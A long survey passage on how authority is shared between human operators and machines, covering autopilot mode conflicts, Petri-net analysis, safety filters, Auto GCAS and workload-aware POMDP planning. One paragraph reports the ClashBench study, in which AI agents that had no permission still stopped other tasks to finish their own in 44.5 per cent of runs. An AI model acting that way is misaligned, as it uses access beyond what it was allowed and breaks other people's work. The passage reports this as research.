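Mercier and colleagues' experiment with the controller tested only whether changing the operator's display could end the battery conflict, and it used eye-tracking data about what the operator had missed. They left for later whether the robot could adapt its plan after an unexpected takeover, and whether it could take authority when the operator failed to act. They also left open which criteria should justify a change of authority, a question they call "meta-authority".

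Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose such a criterion, at the price of putting the operator back into the calculation as a single number. Let Δ be the expected saving if the operator controls the system from now on instead of the machine. Let h be the cost to the operator of taking over, in attention for instance, and p the probability that an override by the operator actually goes through. An override then costs h and saves Δ with probability p, so it is worthwhile when

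pΔ ≥ h, or Δ ≥ h/p

With h at 1, the saving must be at least 2 if p is 0.5 and at least 10 if p is 0.1. A handover that the machine agrees to is certain to succeed, but the machine's part in it adds a cost a. It is better than an override when (1 − p)Δ is greater than a.

On the task of holding a small drone at the right altitude, this method had a lower cost than leaving either the human or the machine always in control. Banik and Hovakimyan outline a way to estimate p from past interventions, but leave calibration on real operators to future work. They also assume that the human and the machine are minimising the same cost, which excludes conflicts like the one over the battery, where the operator and the robot had different goals.

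Any such rule also has to be enforced. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents tasks that required something another task was already using, such as a file lock, a network port or a meeting room. The agents were technically able to stop the other task but did not have permission to. In the terms used above, they should have had only access, but the system gave them pre-emption. Across 17 models and 268 test cases, the agent completed its own task and made the other one fail in 44.5 per cent of runs. Instructing the agents not to affect existing tasks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

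This is a reason to build the limits into the software that allocates the resource. The robot's Petri nets, for example, let a task acquire the wheel only if the agent behind it has enough authority. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that users should similarly be able to limit an AI agent's resources, tools and tasks without specifying its every action.

### Searching an autopilot for conflicts before flight

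Petri nets can also reveal conflicts in a design before anyone uses it. Pizziol and colleagues developed a method for this from real automation surprises. In one, in July 2011, a test team's unmanned helicopter, Ressac, was flying itself to its first waypoint when it began to rain, and a safety pilot took manual control in order to land. On the way, the pilot happened to fly over the waypoint. The software therefore moved on to the next phase of the mission, but the human side of the procedure stayed where it was because the takeover had suspended it. When the rain stopped, the pilot switched the automation back on. The team expected the helicopter to head for the first waypoint, but it set off for the second. Nobody on the team interpreted this correctly, and they began to panic.

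Pizziol and colleagues model such cases with two tokens, one for the state of the machine and one for the state that the human has been able to follow. Suppose an autopilot can be in state S1 or S2, and both tokens start in S1. There are two ways to reach S2:

- In a shared transition, the pilot orders the change or notices it. The transition needs both tokens in S1 and moves both to S2.
- In a hidden transition, the autopilot changes state by itself and the pilot does not find out. Only the autopilot's token moves to S2.

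After the hidden transition, the pilot's token is still in S1 but the autopilot's is not, so the shared transition can no longer fire. Pizziol and colleagues call such a transition dead and use it as the sign of a conflict because software can find dead transitions automatically. They consider the alternative, listing every way the pilot's beliefs and the autopilot's state might disagree, hardly possible.

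The same method covers variations in which the autopilot cancels a pilot's command without the pilot noticing, or in which a command has a side effect, such as a change to the heading mode that also changes the vertical mode.

Sometimes the machine's sequence gets stuck. In one case, the pilot of an MD-88 airliner set a target altitude, and the autopilot began to level off as the aircraft approached it. The pilot then selected a mode that holds a constant rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and the step that would have armed it again had already passed. The aircraft climbed through the target altitude, and the pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm." In the Petri net, the autopilot has no transition left that would make it hold the altitude.

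The pilot's token moves when the pilot operates the autopilot or perceives a change. Pizziol and colleagues say it represents "objective situation awareness" and do not intend it as a psychological model. The computer scientist John Rushby had earlier compared an autopilot's behaviour with an explicit model of what the pilot believed about it. Pizziol and colleagues wanted to avoid such a model because it requires assumptions about the gaps in pilots' knowledge.

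Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, designed an autopilot with features from several real ones and searched it for dead transitions. They found three automatic changes that were certain to cause one:

- When the aircraft is flying level within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot makes it climb at 1,000 feet per minute to slow it down.
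- When the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed, the autopilot disconnects. The speed alarm suppresses the alarm for the disconnection, because the two cannot sound at once.
- When the aircraft is descending and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot should switch to a climb. But the target altitude is below the aircraft, which is inconsistent with a climb, so the autopilot levels off instead.

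### Ten pilots in a simulator

Pizziol and colleagues then put ten light-aircraft pilots, with 55 to 12,000 flying hours, through all three situations in a moving flight simulator. The pilots knew that the study was about abnormal situations, and had to explain the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice before they entered the simulator. They then trained for an hour, during which they met, explained and recovered from each of the three situations.

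The test flight lasted 15 minutes. Shortly after take-off, air traffic control told the pilots to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above them, but the autopilot began to climb. Later, as they approached 11,000 feet, a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed and the autopilot disconnected, so the aircraft kept climbing. Finally, during a descent, an instruction to speed up made the autopilot level off. Pizziol and colleagues counted a conflict as solved if the pilot stayed within a set distance of the correct altitude or descent path.

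| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Noticed it | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected during the climb | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The written summary differs slightly from these detailed results. It reports that eight pilots missed the first conflict and that all of them noticed the third. All eight who climbed too high in the first conflict said afterwards that they had noticed nothing, although one of them is recorded in the detailed results as noticing at the time. The tenth pilot avoided this conflict by slowing down in advance. In the third conflict, only one pilot claimed to have understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others thought it had failed.

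The remedy for the second conflict was simply to press the autopilot button, but a quick reaction did not guarantee success. Two of the three pilots who mishandled the conflict took their first relevant step within 9 seconds, sooner than most of the successful pilots.

These results are good evidence that the analysis can find real weaknesses in a design. The pilots had just learned the autopilot's logic and practised these situations, yet most failed in two of the three. Airline pilots have more experience with automation and might do better, although pilots in ordinary service would not have practised the same faults an hour earlier.

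The Petri net represents all three conflicts in the same way, so it did not show which would be worst. The pilots' success, however, differed significantly between them. Pizziol and colleagues attribute this partly to workload and attention. In the first conflict the pilots were busy entering instructions, whereas in the second they were already watching the altimeter because they were close to their target altitude. Every pilot faced the conflicts in the same order, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the results.

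The experiment also could not show how many conflicts the method misses, because it included no automatic changes that the analysis had judged safe. Pizziol and colleagues say that everything the method flags is a conflict that may go unsolved, but they do not guarantee that it finds every such conflict.

### Assumptions about the pilot

The paper acknowledges that the method cannot predict how a pilot will respond. The method also relies on two assumptions about what pilots notice and understand.

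One assumption concerns which changes are hidden from the pilot. When the autopilot began its unwanted climb, the display showed the new vertical speed in red. Pizziol and colleagues still classified the change as hidden because they thought the display was poor enough for pilots to miss it. Most pilots did miss it, but this prediction came from a judgement about people and could not have been derived from the Petri net. The autopilot's disconnection shows how such a judgement can go wrong. In the net, the pilot's token stays at "autopilot on", but all ten pilots noticed that something was wrong because the altimeter kept rising, and the net had no transition for finding out that way.

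The other assumption is that pilots know the autopilot's logic, so a pilot who notices a change also understands the autopilot's new state. The third conflict contradicts this. Eight pilots noticed that the aircraft had stopped descending, but nearly all of them thought this was a fault. If the net had treated the change as noticed, it would have moved the pilot's token to the correct state and shown no conflict.

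Other design checks make different assumptions. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI* (2025) describes a check for a cockpit system in which the pilot is meant to agree or disagree when a sensor becomes unreliable. The study found a sequence in which the pilot does neither, and the system keeps using the bad sensor although a good one is available. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes a method in which analysts list what could go wrong each time a person and a machine exchange information. For example, a recommended landing sequence might keep changing or be impossible to understand. The analysts then trace how this could affect the person's choice between the recommendation and their own judgement. The list can include misunderstandings that a search for dead transitions would miss, provided the analysts think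 of them.

Once a designer knows about a hidden transition, the surest remedy is to remove it, but this is not always possible. An autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft exceeds its speed limit, because no control law can fly the aircraft outside its safe range. In such cases, the designer can train pilots better or make the display explain what happened, although pilots can miss or misread an explanation, as they can any other warning.

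Pizziol and colleagues were therefore working on a version in which the pilot's token can be in several places at once, to show that the pilot may have understood the change, missed it or misinterpreted it. To judge which is most plausible, they assume that pilots miss information more often than they make slips, and they suggest learning the typical misunderstandings from records of past errors. This would reintroduce a partial model of the pilot's beliefs, which the original method was designed to avoid.

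## Can the machine stay safe whatever the operator does?

A machine can prevent some accidents without predicting the operator if it takes control while it can still avoid the accident by itself. Rules of authority determine who may take control, and worst-case design determines the latest moment at which the machine must do so. The designer specifies everything the operator might do before the machine can next respond, such as setting the accelerator to any position. The machine leaves the operator in control only while it could still respond safely after the most harmful of those actions.

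### How early must a car brake?

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. Its control system can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and every half second it either starts braking or leaves the driver in control until the next check. If the car's speed is v, the driver accelerates at a for a time T, and the system then brakes at b, the car needs a distance of

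d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered before braking starts, and the last is the stopping distance from the speed the car has reached by then.

If the driver holds the speed steady, the car covers 10 metres in the half second and needs another 25 to stop, so the system must intervene at least 35 metres from the obstacle. If the driver might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car could reach 21.5 metres per second, and the system must intervene at least about 39 metres away. Even a perfect prediction of the driver would therefore let the system intervene only about 4 metres closer to the obstacle.

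The result changes if the system has to warn the driver three seconds before it brakes, so that T is 3 instead of 0.5:

| Time before braking starts | Driver holds speed | Driver might accelerate | Cost of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 35 m | 39 m | 4 m |
| 3 seconds | 85 m | 126 m | 41 m |

The delay is six times as long, but the effect of ignorance is almost ten times as large, because a driver who accelerates for longer also reaches a higher speed.

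A warning at the longer distance, 126 metres, would be a nuisance because it would sound on many ordinary approaches before the driver had any reason to brake. A driver who brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 100 metres to stop. If the system could rule out acceleration, it could wait until 85 metres, when this driver would already be slowing down. A decision model is much more useful to a machine that has to act early, for instance to give a warning or return control, than to one that can wait and act alone.

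Worst-case design also depends on the machine's model of the vehicle. If a wet road halves the available braking, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second rises from 25 metres to 50. In the half-second case, leaving the wet road out of the model would matter far more than not knowing what the driver will do.

### Reachable sets and games

For more complicated machines, engineers use reachable sets, which contain every state a system could be in after a given time, whatever the operator does within stated limits. If the driver in the example can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3, the car will have moved between 9 and 10.4 metres after half a second. After three seconds, it could have travelled anywhere from 25 metres, if it braked to a stop, to 73.5. The machine has to intervene before this set includes any state from which an accident is unavoidable.

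Engineers find the unavoidable accidents by working backwards. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of the road, with negative values for an accident. V(x) is then the smallest margin that will ever occur if the machine controls the vehicle as well as possible from now on:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here u is the machine's action and f(x, u) is the next state. The machine can avoid an accident from every state in which V is at least zero. The equation has no term for the operator because it describes what happens after the machine has taken over all the controls.

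Sometimes another person keeps acting, such as a pedestrian, or an operator who still holds one of the controls. The calculation then becomes a game against an unknown player, whose action is d:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The machine chooses the best action assuming that the other player will respond in the most harmful way. This works even if the player is not hostile, and the designer doesn't have to model what the player wants, only set limits on d, such as how fast a pedestrian can run. Operators may adapt to the machine, which is a serious problem for models fitted to past behaviour, but the guarantee still holds as long as they stay within those limits.

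If the limits are wide, however, the machine may have almost no safe states left. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they designed an assistant for racing drivers. An opponent determined to cause a collision can swerve into the car alongside, so an assistant that planned for such an opponent would never let its driver overtake. They therefore dropped the worst-case assumption for the other car, which meant they could no longer guarantee that there would be no collisions.

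### Safety filters with human drivers

Oh and colleagues' assistant is a safety filter, a program that checks each of the operator's commands and changes any that would make an accident unavoidable. Exact methods for calculating V can handle only about six continuous variables, but the racing assistant received 133 numbers about the car, the track and the nearest opponent. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate V, which took more than three weeks in a racing simulator.

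They compared two filters based on the same network. The last-resort filter left the driver alone while V was above zero and then took over completely. The smoother filter chose the action closest to the driver's own that satisfied

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where Q(x, u) is the smallest margin that will occur if the car takes action u now and the best actions afterwards, and γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If γ were 0.9, for example, a margin of 10 could fall no lower than 9 in one step. This filter starts correcting earlier, but usually by less. Neither filter has a model of the driver's intentions.

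In the experiment, 83 people first drove unaided for five minutes. They then drove for ten minutes with one of the filters or with no help, knowing only that they might receive assistance. Drivers with the smoother filter had almost no failures, and left the track significantly less often than unaided drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, but they interfered in different ways:

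| | Last-resort filter | Smoother filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.305 | 0.184 |

Drivers felt significantly more in control with the smoother filter, although it intervened more often. A filter that waits until the last moment gives the operator the most freedom beforehand, but it must then override them suddenly and completely, which tends to surprise operators. The low failure rate is good evidence of safety for this car on this track, but not proof, because the network only approximates V.

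The same approach can work for accidents that are hard to define as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a learned filter for a robot arm controlled by a remote operator. The filter blocked the operator's attempt to pull an open bag of sweets up sharply by its base, but when the operator moved the bag from side to side, it only slowed the movement enough to keep the sweets in.

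### Limiting how badly a person may behave

A robot that plans for the worst case may be unable to finish its task. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot arm that arranges blocks while a person may move them too. If the person can make one move for each of the robot's, they can undo everything the robot does. Earlier worst-case methods avoided this by assuming that the person would interfere only a limited number of times, for instance 30. After the thirtieth time, the robot would act as though the person would never interfere again, although by then it arguably has more reason to expect interference.

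Muvvala and colleagues replaced the cap with a stochastic game, in which players choose their actions but chance affects the outcomes. The robot's probability of finishing from state s, written p(s), is

p(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′)·p(s′) on the robot's turn

p(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′)·p(s′) on the person's turn

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The person still chooses whatever is worst for the robot, but chance may now help the robot. In one version, the person has a 5 per cent chance at every state of ceasing to interfere for good. After 60 states, the probability that the person has stopped is about 95 per cent. The robot will therefore probably finish, provided that the 5 per cent is realistic.

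The tests mainly measured computing time. With five objects, going from four locations to nine raised the number of states from 148 to 2.3 million and the time to compute a strategy from a fraction of a second to 11 minutes. With ten locations, the program ran out of memory. Muvvala and colleagues also had a robot arm play noughts and crosses against a person, in a version where either player might put a piece in the wrong cell. The robot allowed for such mistakes by both players, but this was a demonstration and did not measure how well the method works with people in general.

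*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to plan a robot's actions when its human partner wants to finish the task but acts independently and makes mistakes. In the paper's computer game, a robot and a person repair two devices on a grid of 12 cells. For each repair, the person has to fetch a part, and then both must work on the device together. The robot does not know which device the person prefers to repair first.

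Planning for such a partner is circular, because a helpful person's actions depend on what the robot does, and the robot has no plan yet. You et al. therefore first calculated the value Q(a) of each joint action a as if the person controlled the robot as well. They then simulated a less reliable person by setting the probability of each joint action proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where T is called the temperature. At a temperature near zero, the simulated person considers only the best actions, and at higher temperatures they sometimes choose worse ones.

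The robot's planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when part of the state must be inferred. Here the hidden parts are the person's preference and current plan. The resulting policy does well on average over the simulated behaviours, which is a weaker standard than being safe under all of them.

You and colleagues tested policies made with three temperatures on simulated partners, and then on ten people who each played eight rounds with each policy:

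| Temperature used in planning | Success with simulated partners | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% |

People often forgot to fetch a part and had to go back for it. The policy made at temperature 0 did not allow for this and got stuck, but the other two usually recovered. This is strong evidence that planning for mistakes helped in this game, even though You and colleagues had no recordings of people to learn from. With only ten people, the difference between 81 and 75 per cent is too small to show which of the two higher temperatures is better.

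The method assumes the robot knows the task and the few goals a person might have. Computing the widest policy for a very small grid took almost two hours on a laptop. A success rate of 81 per cent is useful when a failure means losing a round of a game, but it would not be acceptable for preventing an aircraft from hitting the ground.

### Predictions that widen when they fail

A robot can also use a prediction while the prediction is accurate and become more cautious when it no longer is. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this method for a small quadcopter flying around a person on foot. The robot assumes that the person is probably walking directly towards one of several known destinations. The rationality parameter β, described earlier, determines how strongly the robot expects the person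 to keep to the direct route.

Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains the person, not of how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a spill on the floor may be perfectly rational, but will look irrational to a robot that cannot detect the spill. After each step u, the robot updates the probability b(β) of each value of β:

new b(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) · b(β)

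Suppose the quadcopter is 90 per cent confident in its model of the person, and that an unexpected step has a probability of 1 per cent if the model is good and 10 per cent if it is poor. One such step reduces that confidence to about 47 per cent, and a second reduces it to about 8 per cent. The area where the person might be then grows, so the quadcopter keeps further away. Older observations gradually count for less, so the quadcopter does not remain confident just because the person was predictable for a long time.

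The planner rejects any point on a route where the probability of a collision is above 1 per cent. It also uses a worst-case limit on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path. The 1 per cent limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1 per cent, the total would be almost 10 per cent. However, the risks at different moments of a person's walk are far from independent, and the quadcopter keeps replanning as it flies.

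Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. They compared their adaptive robot with two whose confidence in the model was fixed, one at a high level and one at a low level. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known destination. When people had to avoid a spill that the model did not include, the adaptive robot usually kept a greater distance and arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown destination, it kept a similar distance but arrived several seconds sooner.

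The recorded people could not react to the simulated robot, and the method assumes that people do not react. This assumption is reasonable for a tiny drone that keeps out of the way, but not for an autopilot whose actions affect what the pilot does next. The method also becomes more cautious only after at least one surprising action. With a slow walker, the robot still has time to move away, but a pilot's first surprising action may be the override itself. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) builds on this work by using specialised hardware to speed up the predictions.

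### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a tight turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or be concentrating on a target. These pilots would need different help, but the aircraft has to pull up in each case, so the system doesn't have to determine what is wrong with the pilot.

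According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an official Air Force account, the system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, puts it into a 5 g climb (five times the force of gravity), and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

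Unlike an automated car, Auto GCAS can return control without checking that the pilot is ready. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft descends again, the system can intervene again.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and third to prevent collisions. The system waits until just before recovery becomes impossible because of the second requirement. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low, dive at targets and manoeuvre hard, so a system that intervened early would often interrupt a pilot who was in full control. By the time the system acts, hardly any pilot would still want to continue on the same path, so it can rely on a single, very safe assumption about the pilot's goals, that they do not want to hit the ground.

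Intervening earlier would restrict how low pilots could dive. By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 250 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees loses about 210 metres of height while it levels out at 5 g, ignoring the time it takes to roll upright. It loses another 125 metres for every second before the recovery starts. A compulsory three-second warning would therefore raise the height at which the system had to act from about 210 metres to about 585 metres, and pilots could no longer make such a dive below that without triggering it.

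Before the Air Force introduced the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent. In one later emergency that Shapiro describes, a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. It recovered with less than four seconds left. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, could not tell whether the student or the system had pulled up until they watched the cockpit recording.

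The number of confirmed rescues has risen steadily. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, including a rescue in July 2020. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 and 13. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

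All these counts come from organisations that built or use the system, but the rescue of an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground is hard to dispute. Other cases may be less clear, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time. The total has already passed the 10 lives the Air Force expected to save over the F-16's remaining service life. Flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of all F-16 deaths, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these.

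The totals do not include unnecessary recoveries, so they are little help in judging how well the system avoids interfering. Pilots initially resisted it because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme. The first rescue, a few weeks after installation, changed many minds. The Air Force introduced the system on the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

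Pilots can override Auto GCAS, so its protection still depends on what they do. It also relies on satellite positioning and its map, and can't avoid a hill missing from the map. Like Auto GCAS, MCAS had no model of the pilot, and one false reading was enough to activate it. Designing for anything the operator might do does not protect against errors in the machine's own information.

Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because their pilots may change course. A pilot who starts a 5 g turn can move an aircraft about 6 metres from its predicted path in half a second, but about 220 metres in three seconds. A system that had to allow for every such turn well in advance would prevent fighters from training close together. The Air Force's combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft therefore also waits until the last moment, and the aircraft use a data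 link to share their positions and speeds and coordinate their escapes. AFRL had the algorithms ready after flight tests in 2017, but when Wetsig wrote, the system still lacked a data link fast and secure enough for everyday use.

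## Is it enough to estimate the operator's mental state?

An estimate of the operator's mental state can help a machine decide when to ask for help, but it is not enough to decide who should be in control. It does not predict what the operator will do next, and in realistic tests the estimates have often been little better than guesses.

Auto GCAS can ignore the pilot's condition because it acts only in the last few seconds before a collision. A machine that shares work with an operator throughout a mission cannot wait that long, and predicting the operator's decisions may be too hard. Many researchers therefore work on the narrower problem of detecting whether the operator is overloaded, tunnelled or otherwise unavailable. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming* (Chanel, Roy and colleagues, 2020) argues that this information should affect who does what. Designers usually give each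 task to the more skilled agent, but a skilled operator who is overloaded may do the task worse than the machine would. Chanel and colleagues add that operators may not accept a machine that takes the initiative while they are coping well.

### Detecting tunnelling from gaze and heart rate

After the search-robot experiments, Tessier and Dehais described a detector of attentional tunnelling that combines five measurements. Three come from the eye tracker: the share of time the operator spends looking at the video, the number of screen areas they look at in a given period, and how often they switch between areas. These give a score for focus. The operator's heart rate and its standard deviation give a score for cardiac stress. The detector combines the two scores into a tunnelling score, which it displays as green, yellow or red.

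The detector combines the measurements using fuzzy rules, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "the operator looks mostly at the video" is true to degree 0.8 and "the operator rarely switches areas" is true to degree 0.6. A rule that requires both commonly uses the smaller number, 0.6. Because experts write the rules, the detector needs few recordings, but its output depends on what the experts think tunnelling looks like.

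Tessier and Dehais give the results for two participants, whose scores both rose to red during manual steering. The experimenters had classified one participant as tunnelled, and this participant's score stayed red. The other had understood the conflict with the robot, but this participant's score fell to green only about 10 seconds after the conflict had ended. Tessier and Dehais say that both results match the observed behaviour. But when the battery fault occurred, both scores were red, although one participant was about to persist and the other to let go. The robot could not have used the score at that moment to predict what either would do.

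Even an operator who understands the situation may not act as the machine predicts. In the follow-up experiment, two of the 11 participants said they had understood the robot's message but kept steering because they thought the battery would last.

Tunnelling is also hard to measure because its definition includes a judgement. *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) quotes the psychologist Christopher Wickens's definition: attending to one thing for "longer than optimal", given the expected consequences of neglecting others. An eye tracker can measure how long an operator looks at the video, but not how long would be optimal. For example, someone trying to read a small message on a target has good reason to keep looking.

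Regis and colleagues looked for signs of tunnelling that don't depend on the screen layout. Their program classifies each eye-tracker sample as a blink, a rapid eye movement or part of a fixation, and sorts fixations into short, medium and long, with boundaries at 240 and 320 milliseconds. They compared two groups from the search-robot experiments. One group saw the usual battery alarms, and 8 of the 12 people in it tunnelled. The other group saw a message in place of the video, and all 11 people noticed the fault. After the fault, the first group's eyes moved more slowly on average, and the groups differed in how much time they spent on short and medium fixations.

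However, the groups saw different displays, and a message that suddenly replaces a video may make people move their eyes whatever their mental state. The first group also included four people who had not tunnelled. A stronger test would compare operators who had tunnelled with operators who had not, using the same display for both.

### How a POMDP works

A detector produces uncertain readings, and the machine still has to decide how to act on them. A POMDP is a way of making such decisions. To set one up, a designer specifies:

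- the possible states, such as "operator free" and "operator busy", which the machine may be unable to observe directly
- the machine's actions, such as asking the operator or doing the task alone
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a is followed by a change from state s to state s′
- the probability P(o | s′) that the detector gives reading o when the state is s′
- the reward for each action in each state.

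The machine keeps a belief b(s), which is the probability it assigns to each state s. After each action a and reading o, it updates this belief:

new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum over all states s predicts how the state may have changed since the last reading. Multiplying by P(o | s′) then corrects this prediction using the new reading.

A policy specifies which action to take for each belief. Suppose a robot must determine whether a blurred photograph shows a person. Asking the operator earns 10 points if the operator is free and loses 5 if the operator is busy, while deciding alone earns 3. If the robot believes the operator is free with probability b, asking earns 10b − 5(1 − b) points on average. This is more than 3 when b is above about 0.53, so the robot should ask in that case.

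This calculation considers only the next step. A full policy also takes later steps into account, by choosing the action that gives the highest value in

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, b′ is the belief after reading o, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The robot might find, for instance, that it should wait for another reading before interrupting. Software usually computes an approximate policy before the mission, so during the mission the machine only has to update its belief and look up the action.

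The hidden state in this example is whether the operator is busy, not what they intend to do. The designer still has to make assumptions about how operators behave, such as how often a free operator identifies the photograph correctly.

*MOMDP-based target search mission taking into account the human operator's cognitive state* (De Souza, Chanel and Dehais, 2015) used this method to plan for a search robot. The robot could observe its own mode and the stage of the mission, but not the operator's availability, defined as the opposite of tunnelling. If the robot needed help and the operator seemed unavailable, it could first try to get their attention. De Souza and colleagues reported that the team could generally complete the mission or end it properly, even after several failures. But they tested the policy only in simulation, where operators behave as the modellers assume.

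### Asking when the operator looks free

Gateau, Chanel and colleagues (2016), in *Considering Human’s Non-Deterministic Behavior and his Availability State*, tested a similar policy on ten people. Each participant helped a team of autonomous vehicles identify targets in a search-and-rescue mission while memorising series of digits and entering them on the screen. An eye tracker tracked where on the screen the participant was looking, and the system used this to estimate whether they were available. The policy then chose between asking the participant to identify a target and letting a vehicle do so alone, with a greater risk of error.

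Participants did better on the memory task when the policy used the eye tracker, because the vehicles handled more of the identification themselves when the participant seemed busy. The policy's reward did not include memory scores. According to Chanel and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, the vehicles' average expected reward was of the same order of magnitude with and without the eye tracker, so the mission did not suffer.

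Chanel and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the model's numbers did not come from the experiment. Gateau and colleagues took the average response time from a study of notifications in air traffic control. For the accuracy of the operator and the vehicles in identifying targets, they used what Chanel and colleagues call "fake values". These invented values make the result for the mission much less convincing than the result for memory, because the harm from letting a vehicle decide alone depends on how often it is wrong compared with the operator.

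Eye tracking made it fairly easy to infer what participants were working on in this experiment, because a participant who was looking at the digits was probably working on them. Mental workload is harder to detect, since one person can find the work easy while another, looking at the same display, finds it overwhelming.

### Withholding tasks from a busy pilot

Singh, Roy and Chanel (2022), in *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction*, used heart measurements to estimate the workload of 13 participants as they flew a simulated aircraft and worked with several drones. Participants did not need piloting experience. They had to follow compass headings from air traffic control and avoid restricted zones. From time to time, a drone asked them whether any of nine small pictures showed a person. They also had to remember radio channels for the drones and enter them on a tablet.

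Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, one with the adaptive policy and one without, in varying order. Each mission had two easier and two harder five-minute blocks. In the harder blocks, the restricted zones were closer to the route and the participant had to remember channels for two drones instead of one.

Every six seconds, the policy chose whether to withhold the picture request, the radio-channel request, both, or neither. The system could observe which tasks were under way and whether the participant was performing well. It could not observe workload directly, so a classifier estimated it as low or high from heart rate, which tends to rise with mental workload, and heart-rate variability (how much the time between beats varies), which tends to fall. Singh and colleagues estimated the probabilities of task events and changes in performance from an earlier experiment with 14 people.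 Because each block contained 50 six-second steps, they assumed a 1-in-50 chance that workload would change at each step.

| Measure | Difference with the adaptive policy |
|---|---|
| Workload ratings after each block | Significantly lower |
| Mental, physical and time demands, effort and frustration | Significantly lower |
| Participants' ratings of their own performance and engagement | Not significant |
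| Flying score | Significantly higher |
| Overall performance score | Not significant |
| Heart rate and heart-rate variability | Not significant |

The difference in workload ratings was large, and the ratings rose less from the easier to the harder blocks when the policy was active. The F of 136.55 printed for the flying score does not fit the reported effect size of 0.53. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place, since an F of about 13.7 would fit. The result would still be significant at that value.

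Singh and colleagues suggest that the heart measures did not change because participants remained engaged while finding the work easier. That is possible, but the measures may also have been too insensitive to detect a real difference. Heart rate did not differ significantly even between the easier and harder blocks, although heart-rate variability did.

### How accurate was the workload estimate?

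The classifier came from the earlier experiment, which Singh, Chanel and Roy (2021) describe in *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*. Each of the 14 participants flew four missions of eight minutes, alternating between low and high workload. The researchers recorded brain activity, heart activity and eye movements, divided the recordings into six-second windows, and tried seven kinds of classifier. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best results depended heavily on which data they used for training:

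| Training data | Test data | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows from all four of a person's missions | The person's other windows | 74.8% |
| A person's first two missions | The same person's last two missions | 59.7% |
| Other people's missions and the person's first two | The person's last two missions | 59.8% |
| Other people's missions only | All of the person's missions | 57.3% |

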